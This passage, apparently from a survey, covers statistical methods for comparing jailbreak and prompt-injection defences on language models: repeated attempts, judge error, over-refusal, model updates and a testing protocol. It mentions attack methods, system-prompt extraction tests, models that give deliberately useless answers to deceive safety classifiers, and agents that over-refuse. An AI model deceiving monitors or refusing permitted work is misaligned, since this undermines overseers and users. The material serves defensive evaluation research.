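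They also sent the 160 prompts from the comparison by Chu and colleagues, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B Chat and sampled 50 answers to each with high randomness. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the prompts. The best of the 17 attacks had reached 88% with about 50 attempts, and many of the others had stayed below 60%. Much of the attacks' apparent power may therefore have come from repeated attempts. The 83% figure does not predict results for current systems, because the model is old, the judge differed from the original one, and some of the prompts were harmless. But it supports the recommendation that anyone presenting a new attack should show that it beats plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

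On a live system, p may also change between attempts. It falls if the provider moves the tester's account into a stricter setting, and it can jump if a request reaches a server that runs a different version. The tester then can't calculate the result of 50 attempts from the result of one, and has to make all 50.

### When the judge makes mistakes

A judge can miss a real success or count a failure as a success. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If a share α of attempts really succeeds, the judge counts TPR × α of all attempts correctly as successes. The other 1 − α really failed, and the judge adds FPR × (1 − α) of all attempts by mistake. Hence

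expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that are equally easy to attack and a judge that correctly classifies 80% of the answers from each. The table shows the error rates their figures imply for 100 attempts on each system.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that really succeed | 50 | 50 |
| True-positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False-positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
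| Real successes counted | 38 | 45 |
| Failures counted as successes | 8 | 15 |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge alone produces the 14-point gap. The choice of judge may also have affected the results of Andriushchenko and colleagues, who scored one attack with two judges. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT-based judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order of the two models.

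The judge's false-positive rate (FPR) also sets a minimum expected score. If no attack succeeds, α is 0 and the expected ASR equals the FPR, so a published ASR of 0.5% means little unless the FPR is well below 0.5%. Repeated attempts raise this minimum. With an FPR of 1% and independent mistakes, a system that never complied would appear to fail on 98% of goals after 392 attempts at each. Real judges tend to repeat their mistakes on similar answers, so the effect is usually smaller, but Beyer and colleagues recommend checking apparent successes by hand whenever an attack makes many attempts.

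What matters in a comparison is the difference between the two systems' errors. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, defines the signed error for one system or condition as

b = FPR × (1 − α) − (1 − TPR) × α,

and shows that the reported difference is wrong by exactly b₂ − b₁. In the example, b is −4 points for System 1 and +10 points for System 2, which gives the 14 points.

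Crayton tested this with questions about invented cities, films and scientists, and compared how often six models made false claims after different follow-up prompts. The judge had a good overall F1 score of 0.916 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, where 1 is perfect), but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% after one prompt to 33.3% after another. With 48 answers per prompt, some of that range may be chance. A paired check on 300 cases gives stronger evidence. One follow-up prompt appeared to raise the rate of false claims by 9.3 percentage points based on the judge's labels, but by only 2.3 based on the reference labels, which came from another language model. A defence could distort a judge's scores in the same way, because it changes how the answers are worded.

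### Recovering the true rate

If the tester knows the judge's error rates, the formula can be turned around:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5 for System 1 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 for System 2. Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The correction fails when the judge does no better than chance, because TPR and FPR are then equal and the denominator is zero.

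To estimate the two error rates, people have to label a sample of answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample needs both real successes, which show how many the judge misses, and real failures, which show how many false alarms it raises. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explain how uncertainty about these rates carries over into the corrected figure. When the number of attacks is very large, the variance of the estimate is approximately

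[α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀] / (TPR − FPR)²,

where m₁ is the number of labelled successes and m₀ the number of labelled failures.

With 100 labelled answers of each kind, the corrected rate for System 1 is 50%, give or take about 9 points at 95% confidence. The estimated difference between the two systems has a margin of about 13 points, even after people have labelled 400 answers. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. A limited number of test attacks adds further uncertainty.

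Labelling is hardest for the best defences because so few attacks on them succeed. If only 1% succeed, people would have to read about 10,000 randomly chosen answers to find 100 successes. Reading only the answers that the judge flagged would save time, but it would not reveal the successes that the judge missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of customer-service agents that found only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault. If a judge recognises one success in five and raises no false alarms, a reported rate of 10% means a true rate of 50%. A reported rate of zero means very little until people have labelled enough answers to estimate how much the judge misses.

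Correcting one system's score with judge error rates measured on another can make the comparison less accurate. Applying System 1's error rates to System 2's score gives (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 73%, which would widen the false gap from 14 points to 23.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this on biology exam questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but two judges' raw scores put Gemma about 12 points behind. A correction with shared error rates put it 22 to 33 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model gave intervals too wide to be useful. Another method starts from the human labels for each model and uses the judge only to refine them. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points. The judges were close to guessing on Gemma's answers, and no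 formula could correct for that. Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's error rates separately for each model, and making a weaker claim when the rates are poor or differ between models.

### How accurate the judges are

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common judges on the same human-labelled answers. On a set of 400 answers that included plain refusals, the best judge, JADES, agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time and had a false-positive rate of 5.8%. JADES splits each harmful request into smaller questions and scores each answer separately. Judges that gave a single overall verdict generally did worse.

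The other set contained 330 answers and no plain refusals. JailbreakBench's judge still agreed with people on 85.5% of them, but only 64.7% of the answers it counted as successes were real successes. Its scores imply about 55 correct detections, 30 false alarms and 18 misses. Using it would give a success rate of 26%, close to the 22% that people found, but only because the misses offset many of the false alarms. A defence that changed the mix of answers could change how far these errors offset each other.

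The answers in both sets came from models no newer than GPT-4o mini. Each set also came from a team that had built one of the six judges, though JADES did best on the other team's set as well as its own team's.

Schwinn and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. They attacked four open models in five ways, collected human labels for 6,642 answers, and found that four published judges did only slightly better than chance on average. HarmBench's judge, which had matched human labels 88.3% of the time on the first of Mu's sets, correctly judged 45% of one model's answers to unmodified harmful requests and 58% of another's.

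Much of the contrast probably comes from how the answers were chosen. People labelled only those that another judge had flagged as harmful, so the sample left out most of the easy cases. Schwinn and colleagues also counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked, while some judges look for useful content. A judge's accuracy therefore depends on the mix of answers and the definition of harm, so testers cannot assume that it carries over to a new defence.

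Schwinn and colleagues corrected success rates by multiplying them by the share of flagged answers that people confirmed. In one comparison, an attack that sends up to 10,000 variants of each request looked the strongest before the correction but was the weakest after it. The correction removes false alarms but does not add the successes that the judge missed. For the two systems in the table, it would give 38% and 45%, although the true rate for both is 50%.

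Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on about 5.3 million answers. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models. The researchers recommend using more than one judge and checking about 100 answers by hand for each new attack or defence. A check of that size can expose a judge that has broken down, but it is too small to correct a comparison to within a few percentage points.

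### Judging a system with hidden parts

Schwinn and colleagues left closed models out of their study because providers change or withdraw them without notice, and because sending harmful requests often got their accounts suspended. Testers who attack closed systems also have trouble scoring the answers.

An output filter may cut an answer off after the first few steps of a harmful procedure. The tester needs to set a rule in advance for whether a partial answer counts as a successful attack. The rule should depend on what the user received, since an attacker can use only that. Cutting answers short may also change the judge's error rates. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence from HarmBench that the measured success rate falls as answers get longer, and suspect that this is partly due to errors by the judge.

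A simpler error occurs when a service returns the same short message for a blocked attack and a technical fault, because the tester may count both as failed attacks. If the true success rate were 50%, faults on a tenth of requests would lower the reported rate to 45%. Sometimes the tester sees no refusal, as when Anthropic has a less capable model answer a flagged request. A judge can easily mistake a fluent, relevant answer without useful detail for a successful attack.

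Most providers also hide the model's full reasoning. This matters little when scoring a jailbreak, as long as the harmful material stays hidden too. But the reasoning might have shown that the model was deliberately giving a useless answer. Schwinn and colleagues cite work by Panfilov and colleagues on models that do this, producing text that sounds harmful and deceives safety classifiers. Prompt injections can be easier to score, because a tester who runs the simulated mailbox doesn't have to judge the text and can just check whether the agent sent the stolen file.

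The most serious problem occurs when a hidden filter resembles the judge. Suppose an undefended model gives 100 harmful answers, and the filter and the judge can each recognise 80 of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, the filter lets 20 through and the judge catches about 16 of those. If they are versions of the same model and miss the same 20, the judge catches none, and the measured attack success rate is zero. The judge's true-positive rate is then 80% on the undefended model and 0% on the defended one, so a correction based on the undefended model would not help. An outside tester usually cannot tell which model the provider's filter is based on.

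Using judges from different developers reduces this risk but does not remove it, since Schwinn and colleagues found that several judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict for some kinds of request. People can check the judge directly by reading a random sample of the answers it called harmless, separately for the defended and undefended systems. Testers should also keep every raw answer and record which attempt produced it. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published results often lack this detail, and without it nobody can rescore the test with a better judge or combine the attempts differently.

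### What a defence costs

A system can reduce its attack success rate to zero by refusing every request, so that rate is informative only alongside a measure of what legitimate users lose.

The most visible drawback of a defence is over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the system wrongly refuses. Testers measure it with requests that resemble dangerous ones but are plainly innocent, such as how to stab a balloon. Beyer and colleagues report that the best-known set, XSTest, is small, while larger sets either contain few difficult examples or include ambiguous ones. A request for help writing an email that looks like phishing, supposedly to learn the warning signs, is ambiguous because developers may disagree about whether the model should answer. Over-refusal tests need only one answer per request, so they are cheap and academic groups can afford large samples.

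A refusal rate measured on a set of tricky questions does not describe ordinary traffic. A filter might refuse 20% of those questions but only 0.1% of everything people ask. Because attacks are rare, even a filter with a low rate of wrongful refusals can block more harmless requests than attacks. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack, and a filter stops 90% of attacks but wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests. In a million requests, it stops 900 attacks and blocks 9,990 harmless requests, about 11 for every attack stopped.

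A defence can also make answers worse without causing any refusals. Testers can measure this by giving the system ordinary tasks with and without the defence. For chatbots, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* describes AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares the tested model's answers with those of a reference model. The score is how often the tested model wins, adjusted for length. For software agents, the natural measure is the share of tasks completed. Testers should measure this both with and without attacks, because an agent that stops work whenever it sees a suspicious document will resist prompt injection but leave its user's job unfinished. A model can also keep its scores on general ability tests and still refuse harmless requests, but Beyer and colleagues observe that many papers on defences report results from such tests and none for over-refusal.

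An average can hide long delays for a few users. If the fast first stage of a filter like OpenAI's adds 0.05 seconds to every request, and the slower second stage adds two seconds to 3% of them, the average delay is 0.11 seconds, but 3% of requests are delayed by more than two seconds. A tester should therefore report the delay for the slowest few per cent of requests as well as the average.

A defence can raise the cost of each completed task by using extra computing and by causing some tasks to fail. MELON, for example, needs a second run, which could roughly double the computing bill. If an agent costs $0.10 per task to run and completes 90% of tasks, each completed task costs about $0.11. A defence that doubles the running cost and reduces completion to 72% raises that to about $0.28, two and a half times as much.

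### Comparing defences on safety and usefulness

The following invented results show why a ranking by attack success rate alone is not enough.

| Defence | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 1% |
| Mild filter | 10% | 3% |
| Strict filter | 5% | 9% |
| Keyword filter | 12% | 10% |

The keyword filter is worse than the mild filter in both columns, so a buyer who cares only about these two measures can discard it. Choosing between the mild and strict filters is harder, because each is better in one column.

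The strict filter may just have a lower threshold, which stops more attacks but also refuses more harmless requests. If the tester controls the thresholds, as with a wrapper, they can adjust both filters until each refuses 3% of harmless requests and then compare the attack success rates. If the strict filter then lets through 14% of attacks and the mild one 10%, the mild filter is better for a business that will accept 3% wrong refusals. The strict filter may be better at 9%, so the tester should repeat the comparison at several refusal rates. The tester cannot change the threshold of a provider's hidden filter, so they can only report its attack success rate and wrong refusal rate at the current setting.

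If the thresholds are fixed, the choice depends on how much worse a successful attack is than a wrong refusal. Suppose again that one request in 1,000 is an attack, and that the rates in the table hold for real traffic. In a million requests, the strict filter prevents 50 more successful attacks than the mild one and refuses 59,940 more harmless requests. It is the better choice only if one successful attack does more damage than about 1,200 wrong refusals. Many people would say that an attack yielding working instructions for a biological weapon does that much damage, but few would say so of one that gets a chatbot to swear.

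This calculation treats every attack as a single attempt. If an attacker can try 50 times, and each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting past the strict filter or a 10% chance of getting past the mild one, the attacker succeeds at least once about 92% of the time against the strict filter and about 99% of the time against the mild one. Unless the provider also limited how often someone could try, the strict filter would give little extra protection against that attacker, while still refusing three times as many harmless requests.

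## Comparing defences on a system that keeps changing

Test results can guide a choice between a mild and a strict filter only if both were tested on the same system. When a researcher compares a new defence with published figures for an older one, an update between the two tests may have made the system harder to attack, easier to attack, or harder for some kinds of attack and easier for others.

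### How updates change robustness

*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested successive versions of OpenAI's GPT models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen in three ways. In the misclassification test, the researchers altered the wording of a task or question and checked whether the model still chose the right label. In the jailbreak test, automated methods rewrote forbidden requests, and GPT-4 judged the answers. In the hallucination test, the model had to choose between a correct answer and a plausible false one.

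None of the three families improved steadily on all the tests. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks better than the versions before and after it, but did worst of the three versions on misclassification and on two of the three hallucination tasks. When Liu and colleagues altered the instructions for labelling sentences as positive or negative, this version got 3.8% right, while the other two got 43% and 56%. However, it got only 18.9% right with the original instructions and often ignored the required answer format. Without the score on the original instructions, the 3.8% would look like a weakness under attack rather than a general failure to follow instructions.

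Liu and colleagues suspect that new safety measures in the November version of GPT-3.5 made it worse at other tasks. OpenAI does not publish enough information for them to check, so they gave a small Qwen model extra safety training on about 20,000 examples. The Qwen model then resisted jailbreaks better but did worse on three of the classification tests. This makes their explanation plausible but does not show what happened inside GPT-3.5.

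They also repeated the misclassification test every week from late January 2024, using OpenAI's general model names. Between 12 and 19 February, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell on three sets of questions and rose on another. OpenAI had switched the name "gpt-3.5-turbo" from the June 2023 snapshot to the January 2024 one on 16 February. A researcher who tested one defence in early February and another at the end of the month under that name would have tested them on different models. GPT-4's results barely changed over the same weeks.

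In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference between GPT-3.5 snapshots with another test. They put a secret key in the system prompt, told the model to protect it, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it from each snapshot. The attacks succeeded 4.63% of the time on the November 2023 snapshot and 16.11% on the next one, from January 2024.

Newer models show the same pattern. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, sent the same 726 hostile prompts to two generations of several model families. Attacks succeeded more often on GPT-5 than on GPT-4o, and more often on Claude Sonnet 4.5 than on Claude Sonnet 3.5, but less often on Mistral's Pixtral Large than on the earlier Pixtral 12B. The group of human raters also changed between the two rounds, from 17 people to 12, which may account for some of the difference. *Non-Monotonic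 Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) describes a way to trace such changes on open models. It replays attacks developed on each of four generations of Google's Gemma against the other three to show which weaknesses survive from one release to the next.

In the most recent study, *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested each of three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests and two kinds of automated attack. One searches for a successful prompt over several steps, and the other rewords the request persuasively in a single step. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

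| | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, all attempts | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Share of attempts that got any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Search, answered attempts only | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

Fable 5 was harder to attack than Opus 4.8, but its successor, Fable 5.1, was the easiest of the three. Against search attacks, Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 comes almost entirely from its empty answers. These could come from the model or from a filter around it, and the totals do not show which. Against persuasion attacks, the differences between the models remain large even among attempts that got an answer.

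Franco tested Fable 5.1 some months after the other two, using a different attacker model because the original attacker was no longer the strongest available. A better attacker would raise the success rate even if the defences had not changed, but it would not explain why the share of successful searches on child-safety requests fell from 10.17% on Fable 5 to 5.49% on Fable 5.1. Franco therefore trusts the direction of the overall change more than its size. Running the new attacker against Fable 5 would have shown how much of the change came from the attacker, but he did not do this. The order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 also reverses if one or two of the judges' five votes are enough to count a search as successful.

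### Why scores from different dates mislead

Suppose that in January, 40% of attacks succeed against a chatbot with no added defence, and defence A reduces this to 20%. The provider then patches the chatbot. In June, 15% of attacks succeed with no added defence, and defence B reduces this to 12%.

| Test | No added defence | With the defence | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A, January | 40% | 20% | One half |
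| Defence B, June | 15% | 12% | One fifth |

A halved the number of successful attacks, while B cut it by only a fifth. Ranking the defences by the attack success rate with each in place would still put B first, with 12% to A's 20%. The patch matters more than either defence here, since attacks succeed less often on the June chatbot with no added defence than on the January chatbot with A.

Comparing the reductions is fairer, but it assumes that A would also have halved the rate in June. That depends on which attacks the patch stops. Out of 100 attacks, 40 succeed in January, and A stops 20 of those. The patch stops 25 of the 40. If those 25 include all 20 that A stops, A stops no further attacks in June and the rate stays at 15%. If A stops all 15 attacks that survive the patch, the rate is zero. If it stops half of them, the rate is 7.5%. B's 12% falls within this range, so the two tests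 cannot show which defence is better on the June system. Such overlap can also reverse the ranking of two wrappers behind a hidden filter.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe answers by 7.57 percentage points on average, compared with 19.8 in the previous release. It cautions that the smaller increase is not direct evidence of safer models, because the systems, requests, attacks and judges all differ between the releases.

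Even a short gap between tests can introduce other differences. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares leading models that its testers attacked in two separate weeks, beginning on 29 June and 13 July. They first screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at a medium level of reasoning, planning to repeat any promising attack at a high level. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 at their second-highest level from the start. Readers can account for the documented dates, but they cannot separate the effect of the model from that of the reasoning level in the first stage.

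### A protocol for a fair comparison

The two defences need to face the same system during the same period, alongside a concurrent control, which is the same system without either defence. A tester can arrange this in eight steps:

1. Before the first query, write down the goals, the number of attempts, the rule for success, the main comparison, and what to do if the system changes.
2. Run every defence and the undefended control in the same period.
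3. Send every goal to each defence and to the control, so that the results can be paired.
4. For each goal, draw the order of the defences and the control at random, and finish that goal before starting the next.
5. Repeat a fixed set of check prompts throughout the test.
6. If the checks reveal a change, analyse the data from before and after it separately, or discard the affected data.
7. Give an adaptive attacker the same budget against each defence.
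8. Record the dates, the settings and every raw output.

The fourth step protects the comparison even if nobody notices an update. The test of 1,000 attacks on each of two wrappers, A and B, and a control takes about 60 hours at the rate Wang and colleagues used on chatbot websites. Suppose A and B each let through 20% of attacks until the provider patches the system at hour 30, and 10% afterwards. If the tester runs A for the first 20 hours and B for the next 20, A scores 20% and B scores 15%, so B looks better only because it was tested later. If the tester instead sends each goal to A, B and the control before moving on to the next goal, A and B both score about 15%.

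The tester should randomise the order of the defences within each goal because one query can affect the next. If B always follows A, B may always be tested on an account that has just sent a suspicious request. A tester with several accounts should also assign them to the defences at random, so that one defence does not get all the accounts the provider already distrusts.

Check prompts are still necessary because the 15% in this example is an average of two systems, neither of which had a 15% success rate. The harmless prompts from statistical tests for silent updates can serve as check prompts, but they can miss a change to a filter. The tester should therefore also repeat some attacks on the undefended system. About 50 attempts before an update and 50 after it would usually reveal a fall from 40% to 15% in the attack success rate. Detecting a fall from 20% to 15% would take about 900 attempts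 before and 900 after, so the checks can miss changes large enough to affect a close comparison.

Researchers have to set the rule for handling a change before they see the results, because otherwise they could discard whichever half of the data makes their defence look worse. They also need to name the main comparison in advance, for a similar reason. If they compare six useless defences with the control, each at the 5% significance level, there could be about a 26% chance that at least one will appear to work (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26, if the comparisons are independent).

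Replaying saved attacks can make a useless defence look effective. Suppose a tester searches for attacks on the undefended system, keeps those that worked once, and replays them on the defended one. If each saved attack works only half the time, the undefended system has a 100% attack success rate because the tester kept only successes, and a defence that does nothing appears to cut that rate to about 50%. The tester can avoid this error by replaying the saved attacks on the undefended system too, where they will also succeed about 50% of the time.

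An adaptive attacker has to search separately against each defence, with the same attacker model, budget and level of information. An attack program that learns should start afresh for each defence, or it will use what it learned from attacking one against the next. A difference between results is hard to interpret when one of these conditions varies, as Franco's change of attacker shows.

#### What to record

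Evertz and colleagues recommend that researchers report the exact model version, how and when they accessed it, the prompts, the settings that control the model's choice of words, and any later processing of the answers. They reviewed 72 peer-reviewed papers from 2023 and 2024 on language models and security. In 53 of them, the details were too vague to identify the model precisely, and none of the 53 discussed the problem.

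Even for an open model, the name alone doesn't fully identify what was tested. Evertz and colleagues attacked copies of CodeLlama 7B that used different numbers of bits to store each weight. In one widely used program for running models, attacks succeeded 69.5% of the time on the 2-bit copy and 14.3% on the 8-bit copy.

For a comparison on a live system, the log also needs to show:

- the time of every query, the defence it tested, and its place in the random order
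- the account, the location and the access route, with any warning or suspension
- the version of each wrapper and of the attacker model
- the complete answer, any label or error code that came with it, and the judge's verdict
- the results of all the check prompts.

Another researcher can use such a log to look for an update the original tester missed, split the data at that point, and recalculate the comparison.

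### How many attacks a comparison needs

Suppose attacks succeed 20% of the time against defence A and 15% against defence B. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level, a tester needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent trials of each defence, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.20 and 0.15, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900.

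| Success rates to distinguish | Independent trials per defence |
|---|---|
| 40% and 20% | About 80 |
| 20% and 15% | About 900 |
| 15% and 12% | About 2,000 |
| 2% and 1% | About 2,300 |

In the January and June example, 80 attacks on each version would probably be enough to show that A works, but showing that B works would take about 2,000 on each. If the June tester used only 320 attacks on each version, B's apparent benefit could easily be due to chance. At 150 queries every three hours, running 2,000 attacks with B and 2,000 without it would take about 80 hours, which gives the provider more time to change the system.

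#### Reused prompts

The formula assumes that every trial is independent. Ten attempts at the same goal are not, because some goals are easier to achieve than others. If each of g goals gets m attempts, the effective number of trials is roughly

gm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where ρ measures how similar the results for one goal are. It is 0 if knowing one result says nothing about the next, and 1 if all attempts at a goal end the same way. With 90 goals, ten attempts at each and ρ = 0.5, the 900 trials are worth only about 164. With ρ = 1, they are worth 90. More attempts give a better estimate for these 90 goals, but they cannot replace a wider range of goals if the claim is about harmful requests in general.

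#### The benefit of pairing

Pairing reduces the number of trials a tester needs, because difficult goals are difficult to achieve against both defences. Suppose the tester tries each of 1,000 goals once against each defence. Attacks get past both defences on 120 goals, past A alone on 80, and past B alone on 30. The success rates are again 20% against A and 15% against B.

Only the 110 goals with different results help to distinguish the defences. The standard error of the difference is √(110 − 50²/1,000) / 1,000, or about 1.0 percentage point. With two unrelated sets of 1,000 goals, it would be 1.7 points. With this much agreement, about 340 paired goals would give the same power as 900 unpaired trials of each defence. Another reason to finish each goal quickly is that an update between the two halves of a pair may make the results agree less, which would reduce the saving.

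#### When no attack succeeds

If 300 independent attacks all fail, the calculation that gave a limit of 0.3% after 1,000 failures gives an upper bound of about 1% on the success rate, at 95% confidence. Reused prompts weaken this bound too. If the 300 attacks were ten attempts at each of 30 goals, and all ten attempts at a goal always gave the same result, they would count as only 30 trials, and the bound would rise to about 10%.

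The bound still does not cover an adaptive attacker. If one attack in 1,000 gets through, a random sample of 300 attacks has a 74% chance of including no successful ones, but an attacker who learns from each failure may find one and keep using it.

In a test with an adaptive attacker, each complete search counts as one independent trial, because the attempts within it depend on earlier ones. If 20 independent searches of 500 attempts each all fail, the tester has made 10,000 queries, but the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that another such search succeeds is still about 14%. This bound applies only to searches by the same kind of attacker with the same budget.

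### What one recent paper reports

*EvoDefense* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a wrapper that uses a small classifier to sort requests into safe and unsafe. Safe requests go to the protected model unchanged. For an unsafe request, a guard model writes a summary of the task, its risks and how to respond, and the protected model receives this summary instead of the request. Another model can score the answer and trigger a revision of the summary, although the main results use only one round.

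Li and colleagues compared the wrapper with six others on seven models, three of them closed (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash). The table shows how well their tests match the protocol.

| Part of the protocol | What Li and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| Undefended control | Results for every model |
| Same goals for every defence | 320 harmful requests from HarmBench throughout the main comparison |
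| Effect on harmless use | Quality of answers to 200 ordinary prompts |
| Exact version of the closed models | Product names without dated snapshots, and both "GPT-5" and "GPT-5-chat" for one model |
| Dates of the queries | None |
| Order of the runs | None |
| Checks for a change during the test | None |
| Uncertainty in the success rates | No confidence intervals |
| Adaptive attack | Up to 20 rounds against each defence tested, on the four open models only |

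The undefended control and the shared goals are strengths. Li and colleagues also ran the competing wrappers themselves, so the comparison does not depend on scores other teams published in other years. On Gemini 3 Flash, their wrapper reduced one attack's success rate from 30.6% to 6.3% (from 98 successful requests to 20). Chance cannot plausibly explain a difference that large. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the same attack's success rate fell from 2.2% to 1.6% (from seven successful requests to five). Even if the wrapper stopped two attacks and let no new ones through, a paired test would give a p-value of 0.5, so this result is no evidence that the wrapper helps Claude.

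The missing dates matter more for Gemini, where the improvement is large. If the team tested the undefended model first and their own wrapper weeks later, an update by Google could have caused part of the improvement. Nothing suggests this happened, but readers can't rule it out. The tests on these models also reused attacks generated against the undefended version. If the undefended score comes from the original search instead of a replay, it may be too high, for the reason given earlier.

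The control also reveals a strange result for Self Defend, a competing wrapper that uses a second model to detect harmful requests. Under one attack, the success rate on Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 4.1% without a defence to 73.8% with Self Defend. A detector that only blocks requests should not make Claude more willing to help. Across all seven models, the success rate of this attack was between 60.6% and 73.8% with Self Defend, although it ranged from 4.1% to 45.9% without a defence. The Self Defend figures may therefore count every attack that the detector missed, whether or not the protected model answered it. Without the undefended scores, a reader would probably have concluded that Self Defend was a weak defence.

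The adaptive tests support a narrower claim about the four open models, where attacks succeeded 30.5% to 45.3% of the time without a defence and 5.6% to 11.3% of the time with EvoDefense. Attacks on each defence had the same limit of 20 rounds, as the protocol requires. But most of the searches by Nasr and colleagues kept improving for 100 to 200 queries, so a longer attack might succeed more often. The results also do not directly measure adaptive attacks on the closed models, whose hidden filters could help the wrapper or make it redundant.

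### What the protocol cannot repair

A provider may use hidden routing to send some requests to a different model. Testing the defences in random order spreads this routing evenly across them if it depends only on server traffic. But randomisation does not solve the problem if routing depends on the wording of the request, because a wrapper can then change which model answers.

Suppose attacks succeed 40% of the time on a provider's main model and 2% on a safer model that answers suspicious requests. Without a wrapper, 80% of attacks go to the safer model, and the overall success rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 40% = 9.6%. A wrapper that rewords requests halves the success rate on the main model to 20%, but it also makes attacks look less suspicious, so only 30% go to the safer model. The overall rate rises to 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 20% = 14.6%. The protocol would correctly show that the wrapper makes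 this system easier to attack, but it would not show why, or that the result could reverse when the provider adjusts its routing.

Defences that react to the test traffic also break the assumption that one trial doesn't affect the next. The undefended control sends every attack to the provider in its original form, so the provider may apply stricter settings to its accounts sooner than to the accounts behind a wrapper. The control then looks safer than it would for a new attacker, and the wrapper's benefit looks too small. Sharing the accounts between all the defences and the control spreads this effect more evenly, but every score then comes from an account the provider already suspects. Using a new account for each goal would help if the provider allows it, but the provider could still link the accounts or patch the system in response to the attacks.

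Some wrappers also learn from attacks. Li and colleagues trained their guard model on records of earlier attempts, but froze it for the evaluation and gave it no access to those records. That makes the trials easier to compare, but the scores do not describe a deployed version that keeps learning. To test such a version, a researcher would have to run several fresh copies through the whole sequence of attacks and treat each copy as one trial.

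The protocol also cannot make later replication possible. Once the provider has changed or withdrawn the system, other researchers can still analyse the log, but they cannot try a new attack on the old system. If they repeat the test on its successor and get a different result, they cannot tell whether the first result was wrong or the defence's effect has changed.

Researchers can still test whether a defence keeps its advantage if they repeat the whole comparison, with a new control, after each major update. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly recommends that organisations treat model updates as security-relevant events and check afterwards whether their protections still work. If defence A beat defence B in all five such comparisons, that would be better evidence of a lasting advantage than one very large test in January.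 If the two were equally good, A would win all five only about 3% of the time, provided the results were independent.

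## Standard benchmarks built on open systems

The main alternative to testing live products is to test an open model and keep the defences, attacks and judge unchanged as well. A provider can change or withdraw a product, but it can't alter a copy of an open model that researchers have already downloaded. Anyone with the same files can then repeat the test years later, and an unannounced update can't be the reason for a different result.

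### JailbreakBench and AgentDojo

Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) standardised most of a jailbreak test in *JailbreakBench*. They assembled 100 harmful goals and paired each with a harmless request on the same topic, to expose defences that refuse too much. They fixed the system prompts, the randomness setting and the maximum answer length, and supplied code for five defences. They did not standardise the attacks, because they expected a good attack to differ from one defence to the next.

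To choose a judge, Chao and colleagues compared six candidates' verdicts with those of three experts. GPT-4 and the open model Llama 3 70B both agreed with the experts more than 90% of the time. They chose Llama because GPT-4 was expensive to query and OpenAI could change it. They also barred participants from using the judge inside their attacks or defences, since a method tuned to the judge could score well without working.

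The benchmark covered two open models and two from OpenAI. After the team released its attack prompts, the success rate of one attack on the OpenAI models fell to about 5%, probably because OpenAI had patched them. Researchers can still run the original test on the open models, although the results can vary with where a model is hosted. Success rates on some open models differed by up to three percentage points between the team's own computers and Together AI's service.

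AgentDojo, also from 2024 and partly by the same researchers as JailbreakBench, provided a similar shared test for prompt injection. Later researchers have reused parts of both. For example, Mu used JailbreakBench's judge, and Nasr and colleagues used AgentDojo's simulated tasks.

### How MLCommons built its jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons began with a test of ordinary safety, *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025), which measures how often a system gives harmful answers to plain requests. The AILuminate family of benchmarks now contains 59,624 test prompts, according to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*.

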